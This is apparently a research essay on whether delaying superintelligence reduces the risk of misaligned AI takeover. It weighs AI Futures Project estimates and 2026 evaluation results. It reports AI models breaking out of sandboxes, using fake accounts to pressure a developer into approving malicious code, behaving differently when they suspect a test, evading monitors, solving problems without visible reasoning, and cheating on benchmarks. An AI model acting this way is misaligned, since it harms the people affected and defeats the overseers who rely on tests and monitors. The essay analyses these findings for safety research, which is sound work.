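| Company spending its lead to regulation | 0.4 years | 5 | 12.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Regulation to sabotage | 1 year | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sabotage to verified slowdown | 3.5 years | 22 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
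| Race to verified slowdown | 5 years | 47 | 9.4 | about 3 | 1.1 |

A company that uses up its lead has only about five weeks more than one that races, but its chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 percentage points higher. If every five weeks of delay reduced the risk by that much, six months would remove all of it.

After that, the gains are much slower and fairly steady. A straight line from Plan C to Plan A rises by 6.5 points a year and would give regulation a 43% chance and sabotage 49%, close to Lifland's figures of 45% and 50%. A curve that removes 14% of the remaining risk each year fits about as well, with 44% and 52%. The line and the curve differ much more beyond six years, where Lifland's figures stop. After ten years, the risk would be about 2% on the line and 15% on the curve.

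Taken together, the figures seem to show a large initial gain followed by a slow climb. A sharp threshold at a known distance would instead produce no gain for years and then a jump. An unknown threshold could produce the slow climb, but it could explain the initial gain only if a solution were quite likely to arrive in those five weeks.

Going from one year to six is 2.6 doublings of the time, and on average each doubling roughly halves the odds of a takeover. But a third of the gain comes in the first seventh of a doubling, so the average is not a reliable way to estimate the value of, say, a three-month pause.

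The smallest yearly gain in the table, five percentage points, is about six times Carlsmith's combined figure for background risk and ordinary deaths. If the gains really came from time, six years of delay would almost certainly be worth having.

### What else changes from plan to plan

The 15-point gain from the race to Plan C is the clearest case of a gain that time can't explain, because the two differ by only five weeks. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Plan C assumes that the leading company's managers are willing to take very costly steps to reduce the risk of a takeover. In the race, companies may spend as little as 1% of their resources on safety. Most of the gain probably comes from who is in charge and how they use the time they have.

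The amount of safety work changes far more than the time does. A comparison of the two extremes shows how much.

| | Race | Verified slowdown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the dangerous stage | 1 year | 6 years | 6 |
| Work by safety researchers | 200 researcher-years | 1 million researcher-years | 5,000 |
| Computing power for safety (years of use of one Nvidia H100 chip or equivalent) | 500,000 | 100 billion | 200,000 |

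The race has the equivalent of 200 researchers working for a year. The slowdown has nearly 170,000 working for six years.

For illustration, suppose that only researcher-years matter, and that each doubling of them cuts the odds of a takeover by the same proportion. A 5,000-fold increase is about 12 doublings, so each would cut the odds by about 15%. If the race lasted six years with the same 200 researchers, the risk would fall from 75% to about 66%. So only about 9 points of Plan A's 47-point advantage would come from the extra time, and the other 38 from having far more researchers. This understates the value of time if some research has to happen in sequence, as Larsen and colleagues argued in 2022.

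Kokotajlo also attributes most of the benefit of a delay to the work done during it. He told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its failures until it was too late to fix them. Developers might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to redo a training run, and those stops would add up. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough, but he finds success within a few years plausible with a billion aligned AI systems, each as good as a human researcher and thinking at 100 times human speed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly argued that people would get much less out of the time gained by any deal if they didn't advance AI much during it or didn't use AI heavily for useful work.

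Publishing research might also lower the risk without adding any time, because more people could check each company's methods. Politics is harder to separate from the rest. Lifland's 72% is conditional on someone attempting a verified slowdown, which can happen only if the American and Chinese governments are worried enough to inspect each other's data centres. Governments that worried would probably insist on more care even during a short delay. The estimate for Plan A therefore partly reflects how things would go under unusually careful leaders, and the authors put the odds of getting that far at 15% or lower.

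This matters for laws that would mainly increase safety effort rather than buy time. Hamamoto describes several kinds of domestic regulation that the AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026. One would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety work that outsiders can see. That is 25 times the minimum in Lifland's definition of a race. If effort accounts for most of the gain in his table, such a rule might do more good than several months of waiting, although it would also slow companies somewhat.

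### Where the authors disagree

Kokotajlo gives the race a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, while his co-author Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55%. For Plan A, the estimates range only from 70% to 81%. They therefore disagree mainly about how badly a rushed job would go, and someone who thinks it would go very badly has much more to gain from the slowdown.

They also disagree about the risk of takeover under Plan C. The scenario reports that Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%.

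Going from the race to Plan C lowers Kokotajlo's risk estimate from 90% to 70% and Greenblatt's from 45% to 20%. In log-odds, those are reductions of 1.9 and 1.7 bits, so the two nearly agree on the size of the effect, as the logistic model would predict.

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree about the rest of the range. If their estimates for Plan A lie within the authors' range, moving from the race to Plan A gains at least 4.4 bits for Kokotajlo and at most 1.8 for Greenblatt. For Greenblatt, the slowdown in Plan A would then be hardly any safer than Plan C, in which a company uses up its lead. He puts the risk under Plan C at about 20%, and no author puts the risk under Plan A below 19%. He can't believe the two are that close, because he calls Plan A the best plan anyone has written up. More likely, the estimates rest on different assumptions about how well people would carry out each plan.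 Hamamoto notes that the authors' estimates for the race use looser assumptions than Lifland's table.

Other figures from the same people also vary with the question asked. Lifland puts the risk under Plan C at about 50% in the scenario and at 60% in his comparison. The project's estimate of about 40% for a strict domestic regime, which Gan used to model a 12-month pause, is 15 points below Lifland's 55% for domestic regulation, perhaps because Lifland's median also covers weak regulation. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A is roughly 15%. This is lower than any author's estimate of the risk of misaligned takeover, though he may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe. Differences of 10 or 15 points are as large as the reduction in risk from replacing the race with Plan C, so the small steps in Lifland's table are well within the noise.

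### Greenblatt's earlier plans

Nine months before *AI 2040* appeared, Greenblatt's (2025) *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* described a set of plans ordered by how much political will they need. *AI 2040* uses similar letters for slightly different plans.

| Plan | Greenblatt, October 2025 | *AI 2040*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation gives ten years for safety work | Verified slowdown with a six-year dangerous stage |
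| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years | Sabotage of China, with a stage of two to three years |
| C | The leading company uses a lead of two to nine months | The leading company spends part of its lead, with a stage of 1.1 years |
| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with little computing power | Race with at least 1% of resources on safety |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Less than 1% of resources on safety |

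Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk ran from 7% for Plan A to 75% for Plan E. Lifland also gives a 75% risk, but for the race, in which companies make at least some safety effort. Greenblatt's 2026 estimate for that race is 45%. He is much more optimistic than Lifland about what a small amount of safety work can do, and his estimate reaches 75% only when safety is almost completely neglected.

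Lifland is also less optimistic about the best plan, putting its risk at 28% against Greenblatt's 7%. Greenblatt's whole range spans 5.3 bits, compared with about three for Lifland's. Some of the difference arises because Greenblatt's range runs from almost no effort to ten years of time for safety work, which is a bigger change than Lifland's range covers.

Dividing Greenblatt's 68 points by ten years gives 6.8 points a year, which is coincidentally very close to the slope of Lifland's figures after the first step. Greenblatt's ten years are time available for safety, while Lifland's six years are the length of a stage. Greenblatt's average also includes the difference between neglect and serious effort, which Lifland's slope leaves out. Estimating the value of delay would require comparing the same work done over a shorter and a longer time, and neither figure comes from such a comparison.

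The two sets of figures also point to different priorities. In 2025 Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. That might make sense given his later estimates. If he still puts the risk under Plan A at 7%, shifting one percentage point of probability from the race to an international deal lowers the overall risk by 0.38 points. Shifting it to a company that spends its lead on safety lowers the risk by 0.25 points, two-thirds as much, and requires persuading only a few people.

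On Lifland's figures, the same shifts are worth 0.47 and 0.15 points, so it is better to work for an international deal unless it is more than three times as hard to bring about. All five authors who gave odds think the race is the most likely outcome, but they put the deal's chances at between 3% and 15%. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much campaigning could change those odds.

### If the slowdown ends without a solution

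Lifland's 72% could come from very different mixtures of partial progress and the chance of a solution.

Suppose that the risk is 75% without a solution, as in the race, and 5% with one. If partial progress achieves nothing, Plan A needs a 67% chance of producing a solution to bring the overall risk down to 28%, and the risk would still be 75% if six years passed without one. If the chance of a solution is only one in three, the overall risk can be 28% only if the six years reduce the risk without a solution by nearly half, to about 40%.

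The same test makes an all-or-nothing reading of Lifland's other figures hard to believe. On that reading, spending five extra weeks on safety under Plan C would have to give a company a 21% chance of finding a solution it would otherwise have missed. It's much more plausible that a careful company makes fewer mistakes with methods it already has. That supports the view that partial progress reduces risk, though it is a reason to value care more than delay.

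Plan A also doesn't have to end after six years, since Kokotajlo says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The AI Futures Project wrote in a reply to the announcement's discussion that the scenario would take more years if researchers couldn't solve alignment in a couple of years with expert-level AI. It added that development would have to stop at a lower level if they couldn't control systems that strong. The 72% therefore applies to a policy of extending the pause until alignment is solved, and would be too optimistic for a treaty with a fixed end date.

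How much Plan A would achieve if carried out poorly is also a matter of judgement. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes Greenblatt's view that the plan is fairly robust, because verification and strong transparency achieve a lot even if governments do the rest badly. thezvi also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that the plan would work as written because he expects false solutions under Plan A too. In his view, its main value is that it might produce evidence frightening enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

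A commenter on the announcement is even more pessimistic, expecting extinction or a permanent loss of control with 98% probability if the leading companies keep advancing at anything like their present pace. The commenter also thinks that regulating the research while allowing it to continue would hardly help. Even if the commenter accepted all three bits of Lifland's improvement, the risk would fall only to 86%.

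## Whether partial progress in alignment research lowers the risk

Lifland and the commenter who expects extinction could agree on how long every delay would last and still disagree about whether safety research that doesn't reach a solution makes a stronger system safer. In 2026 Anthropic and outside evaluators tested several generations of models in quick succession, each more capable than the last, so there are now some measurements relevant to that question.

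If progress is steady, developers should find faults, fix them and see most of the fixes hold in the next model. Bad behaviour should become rarer both in tests and in real use. Falling rates in tests also fit the threshold view, since Yudkowsky expects a misaligned system to pass any test it can recognise. But his argument implies that behaviour in tests and in real use will differ more as models get better at telling the two apart, so the size of that difference is better evidence for choosing between the views than the test score.

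### Better behaviour from a stronger model

The most encouraging figures come from a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model from November, did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). The odds fell about twentyfold in the five months between the two Mythos models. If greater ability by itself made models more likely to break out, Mythos 5.2 should have done worse than Mythos 5.

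Anthropic had good reason to work on this. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

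Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this incident and three others partly on poor operational security and partly on two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with each model, yet a stronger model still had them. That counts against the hope that finding a problem more or less amounts to fixing it.

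The sandbox figures suggest that a company can make progress once it treats such a fault as urgent. Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, after the summer's incidents. The months from June to November are probably the closest thing so far to a test of a short delay that ended without a solution, but it was a poor test because the models, the training and the company's precautions all changed at once.

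The two organisations that studied the AISI incident both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

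### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. As a rough illustration of how much this could matter, suppose a model suspects a test 96% of the time and always stays inside its sandbox when it does. A violation rate of 3.1% would then mean that it broke out in more than three-quarters of the cases where it suspected nothing. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, and the two percentages come from different tests. But Anthropic would have measured the same 3.1% if suspicion made no difference, so that rate alone can't show whether it does.

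A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it by applying interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to transcripts of its behavioural audits. The company counts a transcript if awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the shares of transcripts counted as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

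It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes its surroundings are simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, so in this case the belief accompanied worse behaviour. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so its stated belief can't fully explain what it did. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks its surroundings are simulated.

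Tests could exaggerate the danger of a model like Mythos 5 if it is more reckless when it thinks nothing is at stake. They could also understate the danger of a model that is more careful when it thinks someone is watching. Anyone comparing 39% with 3.1% has to assume that these effects are small or roughly equal in the two models.

Watching a model closely in real use would help, but that is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. One weakening property is models' need to write down their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a report on the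 findings by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems.

In the same research, models were told to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of rounds, so about 16% of all rounds ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

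Anthropic's sandbox test measures what a model does unprompted, and AISI's measures what it can do when told to. As an illustration, multiplying the two rates implies that Mythos 5 would leave its sandbox unnoticed in at most 5.9% of cases (39% × 15%) and Mythos 5.2 in 1.4% (3.1% × 45%), a fourfold improvement despite the weaker monitoring. The improvement would disappear if the true rate for Mythos 5.2, when it did not suspect a test, were about 13% instead of 3.1%. Reading these results as steady progress therefore assumes that the test understated that rate by less than a factor of four.

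### What the "low" rating rests on

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right for the models of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

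A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had accepted a similar claim about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly for the same reason. Since then Anthropic has raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", which its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) attributes to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The rating did not change in November, after the sandbox rate had fallen to 3.1%.

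If METR is right that current AI systems pose little risk because they are weak, people who favour delay shouldn't cite that low risk as proof that partial alignment research works. The protection that weakness provides disappears as systems improve. A delay makes it last longer, which has some value, but after the delay, safety has to come from the research instead. METR's finding doesn't show that the research can't provide it.

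Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers, based on experience with earlier models. This argument depends on results carrying over from one model to the next, and the report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Some people inside the company share that worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

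Even if a lower rate of bad behaviour does carry over, it may still leave a substantial risk. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's AI systems do a reasonable job of following intentions on the vast majority of inputs, and about 80% confident that, if so, this will stay true of early superintelligences, which makes 72% for both. But RohanS thinks that misalignment would still carry more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe in that case, because of the rare exceptions. Cotton-Barratt disagreed and put most of the risk on systems that consistently have large unintended goals, though he thought rare lapses make it likelier that people end up with such systems. Kokotajlo asked whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves, who may obey nearly every time without sharing their masters' aims.

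If harm is proportional to the number of violations, cutting the sandbox violation rate from 39% to 3.1% removes 92% of it. If a single violation is enough to cause a disaster, the benefit depends on how many scenarios the model faces. At 39%, the chance of at least one violation reaches 92% after five independent scenarios. At 3.1%, it reaches 79% after fifty. In that case, partial progress delays the disaster and gives people longer to notice the problem, but doesn't prevent it.

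### What a month is worth when AI does the research

A month of delay could be worth far more if AI systems do the research themselves. A published summary of Greenblatt's thinking on handing research over to AI describes a hypothetical responsible company whose rival may be three months from AI that rapidly improves its own software. To cope, the company has to build extremely powerful AI safely, which might need breakthroughs in machine learning, the theory of agents and philosophy. The summary gives a guess of 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress for this work, so finishing it in three months would require research to go 100 to 500 times as fast as people could manage.

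The summary then lists possible sources of such a speed-up. AI systems might think 50 times as fast as people. Going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 might multiply the pace by another 10 to 20, rather than 100, because extra researchers get in one another's way. Working around the clock triples it again. The total is 1,500 to 3,000, at least three times the most the company needs, so it could waste much of the effort and still reach the speed-up it needs.

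Current speed-ups are far below this. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, perhaps as much as 3. That estimate is for AI research in general, and the speed-up for safety research may well be smaller or larger. The table applies different speed-ups to the summary's range.

| Speed-up | Progress in three months | Time needed for 25 years of progress | Time needed for 125 years |
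|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 25 years | 125 years |
| 1.9 times | 6 months | 13 years | 66 years |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 100 times | 25 years | 3 months | 15 months |
| 500 times | 125 years | 18 days | 3 months |

The tenfold row matters because a tenfold speedup is the summary's rough guess at the most people could get from AI while still checking its work, even with techniques such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Beyond that, checking becomes about as hard as doing the research, since checkers must read the results, learn the new techniques and build up new intuitions. In three months, a company could make 2.5 years of progress that people had checked, or perhaps 125 years of progress that they had to take on trust.

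Plan A's six years at ten times human speed would give 60 years of progress, as much as a three-month lead would give at 240 times human speed. On these figures, much of the benefit of a long delay is that research can go slowly enough to keep people in the loop.

The modest case is worth much more if partial progress lowers the risk than if only reaching a threshold does. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and each year of human-speed progress removes 10% of what remains. Three months at tenfold speed would then lower it to about 38%. If instead nothing helps until the total reaches a threshold somewhere between 25 and 125 years of human-speed progress, those three months would be useless, and so would a fourth. Six years at that speed would have a 35% chance of being enough, if every point in the range is equally likely. On the threshold view, then, an AI speed-up doesn't make a short delay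 useful unless it is so large that people can't follow the work.

### The part that is hard to score

This assumes that AI can do the conceptual work, the fuzzy, philosophical parts of the problem where answers are hard to grade. Greenblatt reportedly thinks that judgement about as good as that of several well-known people in the field would be enough, even though they disagree a great deal. According to the summary, judgement noticeably below human level wouldn't be enough, because conceptual problems don't split into small tasks that weaker AI systems could complete one at a time.

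Evidence on whether AI can automate research changes quickly. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, according to METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026). METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR added a benchmark of conceptual argument to its tests for Mythos 5.1. By November, it thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

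The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives an example of fast research with poor judgement. In two exercises, one in biology and one on rare-earth elements, teams had two working days (16 hours) to produce a research report with the model's help. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. If AI alignment research had the same weakness, a company might get years of plausible papers in a few months without coming much closer to a solution.

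AI agents may cheat even when a benchmark shows whether a method worked, as one did for the agents that Chen and colleagues tested. A Four Signals headline, *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026), reports that Claude then tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. People can catch most cheating on a scored task by rerunning the test. On a conceptual question, they may be unable to tell whether an answer is wrong, let alone whether a mistake was dishonest.

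One proposed remedy is to train conceptual skill directly. AI companies have commercial reasons to improve coding and machine-learning research, and training tasks for these are easy to build, so conceptual ability may lag without a special effort. If it improved, a company could hand over to a smaller model, which would presumably be worse at scheming, and keep more of its lead for testing. Critics reply that the same skill would make a model better at examining its own goals and noticing where they conflict with its developers'. One critic thinks some models may be misaligned but not coherent or far-sighted enough to realise it. This critic would rather keep conceptual reasoning as low as possible at any given level of ability.

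Both sides assume that larger models are more likely to scheme, and that may be wrong. Much of the tendency seems to come from badly labelled data and poorly designed training tasks. If larger models can learn from fewer examples, people might be able to grade each example more carefully, and misbehaviour would then become rarer with scale. The fall in misbehaviour from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 fits that idea too.

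### Results that would favour each view

The most useful result would be the rate of bad behaviour in cases where a model shows no internal sign of suspecting a test. Anthropic already has tools for reading such signs. If Mythos 5.2 also breaks out of its sandbox about 3% of the time in those cases, its good behaviour doesn't depend on suspecting a test, and the case for steady progress becomes much stronger. If the rate is several times higher, and the gap is wider than it was for Mythos 5, Yudkowsky's warning about tests looks right.

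Researchers could also search records of what models did. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four. Repeating the large search for every new model would show whether serious incidents become rarer as test scores improve.

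A more demanding test would be to fix a fault in one generation of models, publicly predict how often it will appear in the next, and measure that generation before anyone applies a new fix. If progress is steady, most fixes should last into the next generation. A fault that kept returning in new forms, as motivated reasoning did after Anthropic had described it, would suggest that developers are treating symptoms. To test automated research, experts could quickly judge a sample of models' conceptual work, then spend months checking it. If they wrongly approved a larger share of the work from stronger models, handing alignment research to models would become more dangerous as models improved, and developers would also be more tempted to do it.

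None of these results would settle the matter for someone who thinks everything changes once an AI system can overpower humans, because every model in the experiments would be too weak to try. But that person should expect predictions of models' behavior to start failing as models get stronger. Each generation that behaves as predicted, including when it doesn't suspect a test, is a reason to expect a smaller change later.

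Outsiders can't run most of these tests. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to confirm or refute, and that companies should publish far more evidence before anyone talks about auditing. That evidence will be hard to get. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

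## Whether institutions and public concern outlast the delay

A delay can be useful even if researchers find no solution, because it can give governments time to pass a law requiring companies to show their evidence to outside evaluators. The benefit depends on how much of that law is still in force when developers start again.

### What extra time can build

Governments work slowly compared with AI companies. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code that the big AI companies use. The European Union took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024, to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

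Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the technology for monitoring a rival country's data centres would take one to two years to prepare. A six-month pause would probably end before inspectors had it. A two-year pause could leave behind working equipment, people who know how to use it and a record of where the chips are.

Longer delays might also change habits. One critic of Plan A wants the world to treat training a new AI as dangerous and needing great care, and thinks this would take several years, longer than the plan's one-year stop. Kokotajlo, answering questions about the AI Futures Project's scenario, said a few decades could leave the world better prepared if the burden of proof shifted to whoever wants to build superintelligence, or if monitoring tools that protect privacy became common. But he could also imagine the decades making things worse, for example if genetically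 enhanced children grew up to race towards superintelligence faster than their parents could have.

All of this helps by restraining careless developers or by making a longer delay possible, though it doesn't tell anyone how to align a superintelligence. The second effect matters even to someone who thinks only a solution counts. In the earlier invented example, each year has a 20% chance of producing a solution, and the risk is 60% without one and 5% with one. Suppose a one-year pause fails and the risk is still 60%. Five more years at the same rate would cut the expected risk to 23%. If the failed pause made those five years 25 percentage points more likely, it still lowered the risk by about nine points. If it used up people's patience and made a longer delay ten points less likely, it raised the risk by nearly four.

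Short pauses sometimes last longer than planned. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop experiments on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

It is less clear that the will to pause AI grows with time. In one online exchange, a participant expected stronger AI systems to give clearer evidence of danger and so win support for a longer pause. Another replied that the cost of pausing would also rise, because even a month's delay would be a huge loss if a modest improvement could automate another 1% to 7% of a country's economy. The first thought governments respond more to fear of disaster than to economic cost, as they did in the COVID lockdowns, but worried that they might come to see powerful AI as essential to national security.

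### How agreements run out

An international deal is the usual way to get a delay of several years. Alexander gives three reasons to expect such a deal to expire, and he thinks the biggest danger is that the governments fall out. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that two countries can fear the same catastrophe and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead or who inspects military sites. Washington would find it hardest to accept the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A is incomplete because it explains how to make computing visible but has no procedures for making decisions.

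A country could also cheat on the deal. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss 1.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would take more than a decade to build dangerous AI. The deal starts only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, but the secret project would have far fewer chips than the leading company. If that company has 15% of the world's chips and progress is proportional to computing power, the secret project would need ten years to do what the company does in one.

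Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous system needs less hardware each year and becomes easier to hide. Alexander expects inspections to stop working once academic-grade hardware is enough to build one, and wants the deal to end before then, within a decade or two. Inspections could fail sooner if the deal doesn't restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $17,000 after ten years, even if chips got no cheaper.

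For a delay of a few years, politics matters much more than the other two. Lifland puts the chance that an international deal dissolves or is badly impaired within five years at roughly 35% to 40%, with wide error bars. In war games run by supporters of a managed slowdown, the regime often broke down. If the yearly chance is constant, Lifland's estimate works out to about 9% a year and 60% over ten years, which roughly matches his group's view that a full halt would plausibly collapse within a decade.

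The same decay applies to what a pause leaves behind. Suppose a pause creates a regulator that lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, and that each year there is a 9% chance that politicians abolish it or make it useless. The regulator then reduces the expected risk by about nine percentage points if superintelligence arrives a year after the pause, six points after five years and four after ten. Research lasts better, since a published safety method remains available whoever wins the next election.

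Lifland prefers Plan A to a full halt partly for this reason. If the deal dissolves after three years, Plan A's managed slowdown will have produced a lot of safety research with improving AI systems, while a halt will have gained the time but produced much less research. He accepts that a halt is simpler and harder to get wrong. A critic of Plan A sees another advantage in a halt, because "no new training" is a line everyone can recognise, and moving past it could weaken the deal.

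### The catch-up argument

A collapsed deal could also leave the world worse prepared than before. If companies keep buying chips while they can't train stronger models, they can use the whole stock when the limits end. Kokotajlo warns about this unused capacity, known as an overhang, when he describes a race that restarts with 10 or 100 times the computing power.

Suppose research goes 2.5 times as fast with ten times the computing power. A dangerous stage that would have lasted 12 months then lasts less than five, and with a hundred times the computing power it lasts less than two. The deal has still postponed superintelligence by years, but researchers have lost most of the months in which they could have studied the most relevant systems. That is a serious loss if those months are worth many ordinary ones.

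History provides only weak support for the worry that AI progress would catch up with its old trend after a delay. One search of other technologies found that such catch-up was uncommon. Land speed records partly and temporarily caught up after an interruption. The US Navy may have done the same between the world wars, though the other great powers' navies did not. Technologies that stall because people lose interest may be a poor guide to one that companies are impatient to resume. Even so, some steps have to happen in order, so extra chips can't remove the whole delay.

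The size of the overhang also depends on the deal. Companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, although they would still want some to run the models they have. Governments could also limit chips directly. One proposal is to destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and specialised machines that make them. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a bigger advantage if nobody else had many. Another proposal would cap computing power and let algorithms improve slowly. Its supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years.

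Governments can also use up an overhang gradually, by raising the limits in small steps while inspections continue. Defenders of a long halt argue that whoever decides when it ends can also decide how fast development goes afterwards. That is true if the ending is planned, but not if a government abandons the halt, so the catch-up argument is mainly a reason to avoid delays that are likely to collapse.

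### What survived earlier delays

Nuclear arms control is the most encouraging precedent. The START treaty was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, and New START replaced it in February 2011. The Quincy Institute gives New START's limits as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 launchers on each side. Under both treaties, the two sides inspected each other's bases and exchanged data on their forces. Inspections lapsed during the 14 months between the treaties, although both governments promised to keep to the spirit of START while they finished its replacement.

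New START weakened well before it ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia*, it no longer wanted American inspectors at its facilities. The Atlantic Council (2026) describes what remained as a "hollow shell". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Donald Trump declined Vladimir Putin's proposal to keep observing its limits (Arms Control Association, *Virtual Briefing*, 2026). The United States and Russia now have no agreed limits on strategic weapons for the first time in over 50 years (Messmer, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, 2026).

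The smaller arsenals have so far outlasted New START, but the system for verifying them has not. Before the treaty expired, Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* warned that even a short new treaty would lack an underlying agreement to base verification on. It compared an informal promise to stay under the old limits to an "unstable equilibrium" that either side could easily upset. This is a bad sign for AI inspectors, whose skills and equipment would be useful after a deal ended only if governments kept letting them in.

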